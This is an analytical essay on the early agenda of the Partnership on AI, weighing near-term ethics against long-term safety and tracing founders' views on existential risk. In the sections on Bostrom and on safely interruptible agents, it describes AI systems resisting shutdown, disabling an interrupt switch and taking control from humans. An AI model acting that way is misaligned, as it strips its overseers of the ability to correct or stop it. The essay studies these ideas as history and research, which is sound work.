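# Near-Term Ethics and Long-Term Safety in the Early Agenda of the Partnership on AI

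## The Partnership on AI and the debate it entered

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its London laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. The nonprofit's full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, and research institutes, charities and civil-liberties groups joined over the following months. The Partnership aimed to develop best practices for artificial intelligence and to improve public understanding of it.

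The Partnership's early agenda dealt mostly with bias, transparency, jobs, collaboration between people and machines, and safety in fields such as medicine and driving. This choice is worth examining because, in the two years before the launch, a good deal of the public argument about AI was about whether machines might one day become so capable that people could no longer control them.

### The alarm of 2014 to 2016

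The book behind much of that argument was *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. The title refers to a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom argues that a machine about as able as a human engineer could help to improve its own design, so the move from human-level to far superhuman ability might take little time. In his view, high intelligence does not bring good values with it, and a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. Most goals, even ones that look harmless, also give a system reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. A system with a slightly wrong goal and a large lead in ability could therefore take control of the future from humans. The possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss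 of human control over the future is usually called existential risk from AI.

Famous people spread the idea well beyond philosophy. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking both issued warnings in late 2014. The following May, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) listed Musk, Hawking and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates among the prominent people who had recently voiced alarm.

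Leading AI researchers from companies and universities made a milder case in an open letter announced on 11 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute (2015), a group that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. They argued that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, a claim researchers could accept without holding any view about extinction.

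The alarm was also less dominant than it can look in retrospect. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, they found that coverage had risen sharply since 2009 and had always been more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about loss of control had grown in recent years, but so had worries about ethics and jobs. Although the study covered only one newspaper, it suggests that superintelligence was one of several fears about AI in 2016. Around 2009, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's scientific society, Horvitz had himself organised a study in which AI researchers assessed how likely superintelligence was. Seven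 years later he became one of the Partnership's first two chairs.

### Near-term ethics and long-term safety

Near-term ethics is concerned with harms from AI systems that are in use or soon will be, such as bias, opacity, job loss and accidents. WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an NPR report on the Partnership's launch, mentioned earlier accusations of racism and sexism against Google's advertising algorithms. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explained to NPR that this happens because a learning algorithm finds whatever pattern its data contain. If the people who clicked on adverts for well-paid jobs in the past were mostly men, the algorithm may learn to show those adverts to men, even though no engineer programmed it to.

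Long-term safety is work on keeping much more capable future AI systems under control and in line with human aims. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) mentions a recent study by Google researchers and colleagues at Oxford on AI systems that malfunction. The description seems to fit *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They considered a machine that learns by trial and error to collect reward, and an operator who sometimes has to interrupt it. Each interruption reduces the machine's reward, so it may learn to avoid the operator or to disable the switch that interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which interruptions do not affect what the machine learns, so it does not learn to resist them. The work was aimed at future systems, since those of 2016 were hardly capable of resisting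 an operator.

Near-term ethics and long-term safety overlap. NPR's report also mentioned a Tesla driver who died when the car's autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. That harm is near-term because it has already happened, but it came from a system failing in conditions its designers had not prepared it for, which also worries researchers concerned with much more capable machines. The word "safety" is used for both concerns, so if a company promised safe AI, a reader could not tell whether it meant better braking or the control of a superintelligence.

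### How the companies set up the Partnership

Accounts differ on how long the companies talked before they formed the partnership. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM, told NPR that they had been talking informally for many years. eWeek reported that research scientists at the five companies had talked for about a year, and that the idea of a joint nonprofit emerged in early 2016.

The public first heard of the Partnership on 1 September 2016, when the *New York Times* published *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which is available from Stanford University. The group had no name yet, but a memorandum circulating among the five companies set out a tentative plan to announce it in mid-September. DeepMind had asked to take part separately from its parent company. Someone the organisers had briefed told the newspaper that the group was modelled on the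 Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work together on free expression and privacy. The reporter also identified a worry that regulators might step in and write rules for the companies' AI work, so the companies were trying to design an organisation to police themselves.

They launched it on 28 September at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. In a joint press release, which appears in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised openly licensed research and recommendations in areas such as ethics and fairness, transparency and privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and the technology's reliability. The founders also published eight commitments, which they called tenets. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became co-chairs "in the interim", according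 to MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft Announce AI Partnership*.

People on the long-term side of the debate responded favorably to the launch. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, welcomed it on the Future of Life Institute's website and reported that Bostrom found the industry's initiative encouraging. Bostrom was answering a request from the Partnership for reactions, so his polite reply is weak evidence of goodwill. Stronger evidence is that Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM among the founders, sat with Bostrom on the institute's scientific advisory board.

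Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the board would have ten seats, one for each of the five companies and the rest for people from universities and nonprofits. The outside seats were empty at launch and were filled on 27 January 2017, when Apple joined and the board grew to twelve. The announcement, in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), names six independent trustees, meaning board members who do not represent a founding company. They included Kambhampati and people from the research laboratory OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. Google and DeepMind shared a seat. The Partnership on AI states in *Transparency and Governance* that its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit representatives. The board approves overall strategy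 and admits new members, but it does not decide the conclusions of individual projects.

The founding companies pledged an undisclosed sum for several years, Xconomy reported, while Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organisation. The Partnership on AI classes its main corporate funding as general operating support so that a company cannot pay for a particular finding, but a founder that dislikes the organisation's general direction can still let its grant lapse. Foundation grants and membership dues from companies later added to this funding, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

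The founders gave the Partnership few powers. They stated in the press release that it did not intend to lobby governments. Terah Lyons, its first executive director, later repeated this and added that it meant to be a resource for policymakers. The Partnership also had no power to sanction members, so its recommendations were not binding on either near-term or long-term issues. The release contains no penalty for a company that ignores a recommendation, and Banavar conceded to WRVO that the group's work would not stop rogue uses of AI.

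The organisation took shape slowly. The table draws on the announcements already described, on *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017) for the first board meeting, and on two Partnership on AI pages, *Progress Through Partnership* and *Working Group Charters*, for the last two rows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2016 | The *New York Times* reports private talks among the five companies |
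| 28 September 2016 | The companies launch the Partnership and publish the tenets |
| 27 January 2017 | Apple joins; the Partnership names six independent trustees |
| 3 February 2017 | The board holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |
| 16 May 2017 | The Partnership announces 22 new partners and seven thematic pillars |
| Later in 2017 | Partners hold their first general meeting, in Berlin |
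| Spring 2018 | The first three working groups meet, on labour and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fair, transparent and accountable AI |

The Partnership announced its thematic pillars, the seven headings under which it organised its work, nearly eight months after the launch, as the second and fifth rows show. People often read the pillars and the tenets together as a single founding statement. Banavar had told NPR in September to expect a specific plan within weeks. When the plan came, Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) noted that the organisation still lacked an executive director.

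The delay matters for deciding who was responsible for the tenets and the pillars. Company researchers launched the tenets before the board had any independent trustees. By the time the pillars appeared, half the trustees were independent, and the board had just held a two-day retreat in Chicago. It is less clear who drafted the pillars. In its May announcement, the Partnership on AI says the board chose activities at the retreat, such as working groups and a fellowship, but refers to the pillars as though they were already in place. So the independent trustees at least accepted the seven headings, and may have helped write them.

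### Three explanations for the agenda

Three explanations of why near-term ethics filled the agenda are worth testing. One is that the companies steered attention away from existential risk. Talk of machines escaping control frightens customers and invites government action, so companies that want to avoid both have reason to offer reporters and officials a different subject, one they can address by improving their products. There is some evidence of this motive. The *Times* reported that the companies feared regulators, and Parloff thought the launch was aimed at least partly at "dispelling and defusing" public concern.

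But a company's wish to avoid regulation is weak evidence of which subject it would want to avoid. The rules that legislators could realistically have written in 2016 concerned cars, privacy and discrimination, all near-term matters. A company that feared only regulation might have done better to talk about the distant future and keep quiet about its advertising system. For the same reason, diversion differs from ethics washing, the charge that a company uses talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding rules. The charge of ethics washing could be true even if nobody in the Partnership had thought about superintelligence, whereas the charge of diversion requires signs that the founders saw existential risk as a topic to be managed and acted on that view.

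A second explanation is that the companies included only what they could all accept. Five rivals, soon six, had to put their names to the same text, and each could refuse whatever it disliked. If they disagreed about superintelligence, leaving it out was the easiest way to agree, and no one needed to intend any effect on public debate. Unlike the diversion account, this explanation implies that other divisive subjects should have dropped out too. There is weak evidence that they did. The *Times* story described the companies discussing jobs, transportation "and even warfare", but the list of research areas in the press release four weeks later includes neither jobs nor warfare. Jobs returned as a pillar in May 2017, while warfare did not. The evidence is weak because the companies introduced their list with "such as" and a press release is short.

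The remaining explanation is that the founders sincerely thought present harms more pressing and believed long-term safety deserved only a small place. People outside the companies held the same opinion, which supports this explanation. Kambhampati, who worked for none of them, told WRVO that he hoped the group would concentrate on current and short-term concerns and leave doomsday scenarios aside. Four months later he was one of the independent trustees. His view was not quite disinterested, since as president of a society of AI researchers he had his own reasons for wanting the public calm. If this explanation is right, long-term safety should also still appear somewhere in the companies' work, as it did in the research that Google's staff published in 2016.

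The three accounts are compatible. An executive can believe that bias matters more than superintelligence and also be glad that it does, and different founders may have had different reasons for signing the same document. Under all three accounts, we would expect the founding documents to contain little about existential risk, so its near absence cannot show which accounts are right. The accounts differ in what we would expect individual founders to have said about existential risk when speaking for themselves.

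## What the founders said about existential risk

Eric Horvitz left a fuller record on existential risk than the Partnership's other founders, including Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM. He organised a panel on AI's long-term future eight years before the Partnership's launch, and returned to the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016. What he wrote before 2016 is good evidence of what he believed, because he can't have had the Partnership in mind.

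### The 2009 panel

Horvitz convened the panel in 2008, while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI asked the panellists, who were established AI researchers, to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and consider whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

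In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman summarised the panel's findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel considered the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Most members doubted that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

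A second group listed the shorter-term challenges and recommended research on privacy, collaboration between people and machines, systems that can explain their reasoning, and defences against criminal uses of AI. The first three reappear in the Partnership's launch press release seven years later. Horvitz had therefore helped to produce much the same agenda before Musk or Bostrom made superintelligence a popular subject. This supports the view that the founders, or at least Horvitz, sincerely thought near-term problems were more pressing.

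The panel's advice also gives some support to the charge of diversion, since the panellists wanted to change what the public worried about. Some thought non-experts felt a sense of urgency, which they connected with Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. But the panel recommended reassurance because it thought the public was mistaken. Diversion and sincerity are hard to separate here, because someone who believes a fear is groundless will naturally try to move the conversation elsewhere.

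The panel was not unanimous. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that panel member David McAllester thought computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, and might within a couple of decades. That isn't quite a prediction that humans will lose control, but it differs greatly from the chairs' summary. Horvitz himself seems to have found the subject's following curious. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a post by Strudelkugel on the technology site Slashdot, quotes his remark to the *New York Times* that "Technologists are replacing religion".

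About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt "no high urgency" and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The panel's scepticism is therefore a poor guide to what researchers thought by 2016, and Horvitz's later writing better reflects his own position.

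### Horvitz's writing in 2014 and 2015

In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which a new panel would assess AI's effects on society every five years. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz 2014) lists eighteen topics for the study, including loss of control. Horvitz describes the worry that superintelligent systems might not act as humans wish and might threaten humanity. He then asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what people could do in advance to make them less likely.

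He leaves those questions open, but writes that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." He expects that studies could reduce anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or how to make them less likely. Under the separate topic of communication, he asks whether anxiety about loss of control could slow or even stop AI research that would benefit humanity. He also thinks that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals, schools and transport will probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people have raised.

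So Horvitz treated the fear of superintelligence as a problem, whether or not superintelligence itself was dangerous. This gave him a reason to calm people before anyone knew if their fear was justified, and it is the best evidence in his early writing for the diversion account. But he also put the question of that danger on the agenda of a study meant to last a century, which suggests he did not want people to stop asking it.

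Horvitz also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Later that month he and Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, wrote a guest post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, for the Computing Community Consortium's blog. They published their fullest statement, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, that October in a magazine for computing professionals. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) argued that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the amount of computation that different problems require. For many problems this amount grows so quickly with problem size that a much better machine can solve only slightly larger cases. A machine that redesigned itself would face the same limits, so each improvement might make the next one harder.

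This argument is weaker than it first looks, because limits on computation rule out endless growth in intelligence but not growth well past the human level. Bostrom's argument requires only the latter. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had explored the question in depth with formal methods, and that self-improvement might still produce "significant jumps in competencies". They also warned that even an autonomous system of modest ability could do great harm if people gave it control of large weapons systems or a big part of the financial markets without careful oversight.

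Their conclusion was that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". "More importantly", they continued, researchers should concentrate on five nearer problems:

- bugs in AI software
- cyberattacks
- instructions that a machine follows too literally
- the handover of control between people and machines
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

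If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, the car might drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger everyone on the road. Dietterich and Horvitz thought many stories about runaway superintelligence were variations on this problem, in which people fail to tell a machine what they really want. They proposed machines that work out what people intend, ask when they are unsure and stay open to correction. If they were right, near-term work on such machines would also help with the long-term problem, and someone could leave superintelligence off an agenda without thinking it unimportant. But Bostrom worried about a system capable enough to prevent correction, and it isn't obvious that methods developed on cars, which passengers can correct, would work on such a system.

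Microsoft publicised the article on its own website. In *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, Linn, a company writer, summarised the near-term risks and then added in her own words, "Another risk to consider: Fear." In the passage she quoted, Dietterich and Horvitz ask only for two-way communication with the public about AI's opportunities and concerns. Her addition shows how easily the company could turn a researcher's argument into a message about fear.

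### Measuring the public's fears

Horvitz also tried to measure how worried people were. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which appeared in the month of the launch, presented the study of *New York Times* coverage that Horvitz mentioned in launch-week interviews. The researchers searched more than three million articles published since January 1986 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and concerns. One concern was loss of control, for which the researchers gave the example of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

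Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years. Because many of the hopes and concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if one of the three workers chose it. They checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The evidence that fear of losing control increased therefore comes from a small and rather noisy set of paragraphs, although Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend when they trained a classifier on their data and ran it on five years of Reddit posts.

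The "ethical concerns" that the study found to be growing were worries that machines lack moral reasoning. It attributes the increase partly to existential worries, citing a 2015 article about Musk and Hawking as an example. None of its seven categories of concern covers biased or unexplained decisions. The study is therefore no evidence that the public was as worried about biased algorithms as about superintelligence, and the Partnership's founders can't have taken their interest in bias from it.

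The paper reveals more about motive. Fast and Horvitz wrote that public concerns can lead to "regulatory activity with potentially serious repercussions", and their first example was a call for governments to regulate AI to prevent existential threats. This weakens the objection that a company afraid of regulation had little reason to avoid superintelligence in particular, because Horvitz, at least, thought talk of existential risk could lead to rules. But their second example was the argument that some algorithms already broke the law through racial profiling, and the Partnership took up that subject anyway.

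### The "echo chamber of anxiety"

In a launch-day report for The Verge, *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, Statt wrote that Horvitz saw recent hyperbole about AI's threats as an "echo chamber of anxiety". Statt added that this was one factor that had pushed Horvitz and his colleagues to form the nonprofit.

This is the most direct statement from any founder that public fear helped to bring the Partnership about, but only the four quoted words are certainly Horvitz's own, and "hyperbole" may be Statt's summary. Statt doesn't specify which threats Horvitz meant. Horvitz could have meant job losses as well as superintelligence, but his 2014 memo had used the word "anxiety" for fears about loss of control, so he more likely meant superintelligence. Anxiety was also only one factor. Horvitz told Statt about hidden human bias in algorithms and the need for companies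 to explain their systems. In the same week, he told Xconomy that research on social and ethical effects had fallen behind the technology, and suggested that the Partnership might pay outside researchers to look for ways to detect bias.

Statt also wrote, as his own observation, that possible government regulation was "looming". Horvitz, who did not oppose regulation outright, told Xconomy that research supported by the Partnership might help policymakers find the particular contexts where regulation was appropriate.

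Horvitz also told Xconomy a little about how the companies agreed on the tenets. He felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but he had the sense that lawyers at other companies were reviewing what the words would mean for business, as one would expect if each company could strike out whatever it disliked. He denied that anyone had felt the final wording was a compromise. His denial is weak evidence, because a co-chair presenting a new alliance of rivals could hardly have said anything else. He gave no sign that anyone had argued over superintelligence.

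### Suleyman, LeCun and Rossi

At a conference in London in June 2015, before the partnership launched, Suleyman described AI as a powerful tool that people would control and limit, and dismissed the idea of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions. His views mattered because DeepMind was openly trying to build general intelligence and had staff researching long-term safety. He ran the part of the company that applied its technology to practical problems, which may partly explain his emphasis.

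Suleyman avoided the subject of existential risk in his launch statements. On the press call, according to Statt, he said AI's benefits would depend on public discussion as well as good algorithms. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, on DeepMind's website, Suleyman (2016) made the same point and called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". These phrases could apply to a biased hiring program or to a superintelligence, so it is hard to tell from them what he thought the Partnership was for.

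LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, was the founder most openly sceptical about existential risk. In an October 2017 interview he said that machines beat people at particular tasks but had less general intelligence than a rat. He thought it made little sense to plan for the control of superintelligence while researchers still lacked basic ideas about how machines could learn how the world works. Given this view, a near-term agenda was sensible, and he needed no public relations motive to support it.

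Rossi came closest to the long-term side of the debate. She advised the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with extinction risk, and in 2015 received a grant from its AI safety programme, which Musk largely funded, to work on building ethical principles into systems that make collective decisions. Yet her launch statement, which Conn published on the institute's website, is about healthcare, financial services and helping people and machines to solve problems together. She promised "trustworthy and beneficial" AI and mentioned no dangers. Her example is a good reason to be careful with all the founders' launch-day remarks, since leaving superintelligence out of a press release shows very little about whether the speaker took it seriously.

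Suleyman, LeCun, Rossi and Horvitz all signed the 2015 open letter, which did not commit them to a view about extinction. Their signatures are therefore consistent with the idea that the Partnership's agenda covered only what everyone could accept, but they don't show that the founders negotiated over existential risk.

### What they have said since

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the signatories included leading figures who had not signed an earlier call for a six-month pause. Horvitz signed the statement, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel with Horvitz.

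Horvitz's signature doesn't necessarily mark a change of mind, since he had argued in 2015 that researchers must study even a very small risk of losing control, and a small chance of extinction could still deserve to be a global priority. The statement is harder to reconcile with his view that the risk was far in the future. Between 2015 and the signing, however, he had seen GPT-4. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) recalls that the behaviour of an early version in August 2022 led him to seek permission to share the confidential model with experts from many fields. His signature can't show what he believed in 2016, before such systems existed.

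Extinction has not become Horvitz's main subject since then. In the same essay, he lists the recognised risks as information integrity, biosecurity, fairness, safety and reliability, and privacy and security. He leaves out extinction and loss of control. He favours policy to "understand, shape, and regulate" AI's influence, and is warmer towards regulation than in his paper with Fast. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) comes nearer to long-term safety, recommending research into sudden jumps in AI's abilities and into "robust human guidance and oversight".

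At an MIT talk in October 2025, Horvitz worried about biological weapons and the loss of human agency, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). His team had used AI to redesign a toxin so that a biotech company's screening system marked the variants as safe. His concern about agency was less dramatic than a machine takeover. He worried that people were letting AI write whole essays for them instead of using it to improve their own. His main concerns in 2025 resembled those of the 2009 panel, which had also worried about malicious uses and about how people and machines should share control. This continuity is hard to explain if his interest in near-term problems was only a response to bad publicity in 2016.

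LeCun's views have changed even less. In 2023 he publicly ridiculed the fear that AI would take over the world, and he did not sign the extinction statement. Suleyman's views have changed the most. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), he argued that containing AI and synthetic biology was one of the central problems of the century. He became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2024, and in November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control.

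## What the tenets and thematic pillars say about safety

The founding companies published eight tenets on launch day, and the word "safety" appears in none of them. Quartz printed the full list, which in shortened form runs:

1. Try to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible.
2. Educate the public, listen to it and ask for its views on the Partnership's work.
3. Support open research and dialogue on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications.
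4. Hold AI research accountable to a broad range of stakeholders.
5. Include businesses, so that members understand the concerns of particular fields.
6. Maximise AI's benefits and address its challenges, through five kinds of work.
7. Make AI systems that people can understand and interpret.
8. Build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

The sixth tenet comes closest to addressing safety. In one of its five parts, the companies promised AI research and technology that is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". The other four parts are about protecting people's privacy and security, respecting everyone AI may affect, keeping researchers socially responsible, and opposing uses of AI that violate human rights or international conventions.

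A robust system keeps working acceptably in conditions its designers did not expect, such as a white trailer against a bright sky. Secure constraints are presumably limits on a system's behaviour that nobody can easily remove, but the companies did not specify who might try, so the wording could cover both hackers and the system itself. A manufacturer could keep the promise by stopping hackers from disabling a warehouse robot's speed limit. Someone worried about superintelligence would want limits that hold even when the system is looking for a way round them, which is much harder to achieve.

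The promise covers research as well as products. This matters for long-term safety because, according to Bostrom, a system could become dangerous while its developers are still improving it, before they sell it.

Two other tenets touch on subjects that matter to long-term safety researchers. In the seventh, the companies wanted AI to be understandable "for purposes of explaining the technology". If people could follow a very capable system's reasoning, they might notice that it was pursuing something its builders never intended, but a clear explanation to a customer would be enough to meet the companies' stated purpose. The eighth tenet is about cooperation among scientists. Such cooperation might discourage companies from skipping precautions in a race to build powerful AI, a danger Bostrom had described, though the companies did not mention a race.

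The Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, an undated page on its old website, differs from the launch-day list only in punctuation and the spelling of "dialogue". In 2017, the independent trustees and new partners left the sentence about secure constraints as the companies had written it.

### Safety in hospitals and on roads

By May 2017 safety was one of the Partnership's seven thematic pillars. Data & Society, a research institute that joined that month, listed Safety-Critical AI first. The order probably means little, since Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, began with labour when she described the pillars to a congressional subcommittee. Xconomy thought several of the pillars closely followed the Asilomar AI Principles, which a gathering of researchers had agreed on earlier in 2017.

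The fullest text of the pillars is in the Partnership on AI's *About Us*, another undated page. The safety pillar opens with the benefits of AI. It could improve results and reduce costs "in such safety-critical areas as healthcare and transportation", and its careful use could prevent "thousands of needless deaths", the only deaths the pillar mentions.

The Partnership wrote that where AI tools supplement or replace human decisions, they must be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect. It then undertook to study how AI is used in practice in safety-critical areas.

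The pillar doesn't mention future systems or systems more capable than people. Engineers call a system "safety-critical" based on where people use it and what happens if it fails, whereas the argument about superintelligence depends on how capable a system is, wherever people use it. The pillar therefore covers a simple program that controls an insulin pump. Read strictly, it would exclude a superintelligent program that only answered questions in an office, although Bostrom would consider that program one of the most dangerous machines ever built.

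The word "fielding" is also narrow, since it leaves out accidents during training. The Partnership was less restrictive in its goals, where it promised best practices for research, development and testing as well as fielding. The pillar's working group also took a broader view later, asking in its charter, the Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), what "safety constraints and values" developers should build into AI systems.

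Starting with hospitals and roads was practical because health and transport authorities already record deaths and injuries, so researchers can check whether a precaution works. No such check was possible for superintelligence in 2017. A new organisation might have chosen these fields to publish useful recommendations within a few years, not to draw attention away from others.

### The other six pillars

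The pillar "Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" contains the Partnership's most detailed account of how a system goes wrong. The Partnership traced biased recommendations to biased data, as Kambhampati had for NPR, and to other choices designers made. It wanted methods to "detect and correct those errors and biases", and systems that could explain the reasons for their inferences.

Two versions of this pillar exist. On its website, the Partnership asks people to be sensitive to "the possibility that there are hidden assumptions and biases in data". In her testimony, Lyons presented these biases as fact and warned that they could lead to "unfair and systematic exclusion" of groups from financial services, jobs and education. The web page has no date, so it isn't clear which version is older. Someone at the Partnership evidently thought the wording on bias worth revising, but the sentences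 about safety and alignment are identical in both versions.

In the pillar "AI, Labor, and the Economy", the Partnership predicted that AI would "undoubtedly" affect the distribution of jobs and the nature of work. It wanted to limit disruption and share the gains widely, while ensuring that competition and innovation were "encouraged and not stifled". The condition about competition and innovation suits companies that sell AI, and no other pillar has a similar one.

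This pillar also extends further into the future than the safety pillar. Most of the job losses people feared from AI had not happened by 2017, but the Partnership proposed to study them anyway. Since it was willing to study harms it could not yet observe, caution about prediction alone does not easily explain why it mentioned no future machines under safety. The Partnership could have replied that economists can learn from two centuries of automation, whereas superintelligence has no history to study.

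Collaborations Between People and AI Systems is about machines that improve human judgment. The Partnership's examples were doctors who make quicker and more accurate diagnoses and drivers who avoid crashes with a car's help. It suggested work on showing people what a system understands about a situation and how confident it is. For instance, a display of everything a car has detected would let an attentive driver notice a trailer the car had missed. The Partnership also suggested work on coordinating the contributions of people and machines, and on ways for machines to work with people "to resolve uncertainties about human goals".

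The remaining pillars are less relevant to safety. Under Social and Societal Influences of AI, the Partnership listed privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights, and warned that technologies that personalise information could manipulate people, by accident or on purpose. AI and Social Good covered projects in education, housing, public health and sustainability, some of them "moonshots" with far-reaching effects.

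Data & Society's list names the last pillar, Special Initiatives, but the website page leaves it out. Lyons's list ends with a paragraph that has no heading but probably belongs to this pillar. She invited projects beyond the other pillars, provided they fitted the tenets, and described the Partnership as "open-minded" about their form. A partner could therefore have proposed work on superintelligence under this pillar, citing the promise about secure constraints as justification.

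### Two phrases with a longer reach

A long-term safety researcher who read the pillars in 2017 would have noticed the word "aligned". By then researchers such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were using "value alignment" for the problem of making a machine's goals match what people want. The problem ranges from small cases, such as the car that Dietterich and Horvitz imagined racing to the airport, up to the superintelligence that Bostrom feared.

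The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, placed its work under this pillar. Two days after the Partnership announced the pillars, the Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017) reported that the institute's researchers would contribute to safety-critical AI, including the alignment of AI tools with the ethics and preferences of the people they affect. It mentioned the institute's earlier work with DeepMind on machines that do not resist interruption, and quoted Bostrom on expanding "collaborations on AI safety". This shows that people whose main concern was superintelligence could read the pillar as an invitation. It is not evidence that the Partnership meant by safety what Bostrom did, because a new member naturally looks for the part of an agenda that fits its work.

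People who dismissed concerns about superintelligence could also accept language about human values. LeCun thought planning for superintelligence made little sense, yet in a statement for the launch, reported by Fortune (2016), he promised that researchers would make advances "with utmost consideration for human values". Such language would have helped rival companies agree on a text, since they didn't have to decide how capable the machines might become.

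The phrase "uncertainties about human goals" connects more precisely with long-term safety. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them. Suppose a medical system believes there is a 95% chance that a patient would want a treatment, which would then do 10 units of good, and a 5% chance that she would object, in which case giving it would do 100 units of harm. If the system goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it asks first and gives the treatment only if she agrees, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus any loss from asking. Asking is better as long as that loss is less than 5 units.

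If the system were certain that she wanted the treatment, it would gain nothing by asking. Russell and others therefore hoped that uncertainty about human goals could make even very capable machines willing to accept correction. The incentive to accept it weakens as the machine grows more confident, rightly or wrongly, so the idea is far from a complete answer to loss of control.

The phrase probably came to the Partnership from Horvitz's work on user interfaces. In a 1999 paper, he advised software designers to consider uncertainty about a user's goals and to use dialogue to resolve it. His example was a program that read emails and offered to put meetings in a calendar. In 2015 he and Dietterich recommended machines that ask when they are unsure, and linked the idea to stories of runaway superintelligence, so at least one of the Partnership's founders knew that it also applied to controlling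 much more capable machines. It is not known who drafted the collaboration pillar, but Horvitz, as co-chair, is a likely influence.

### How "containment" and "safety" entered the goals

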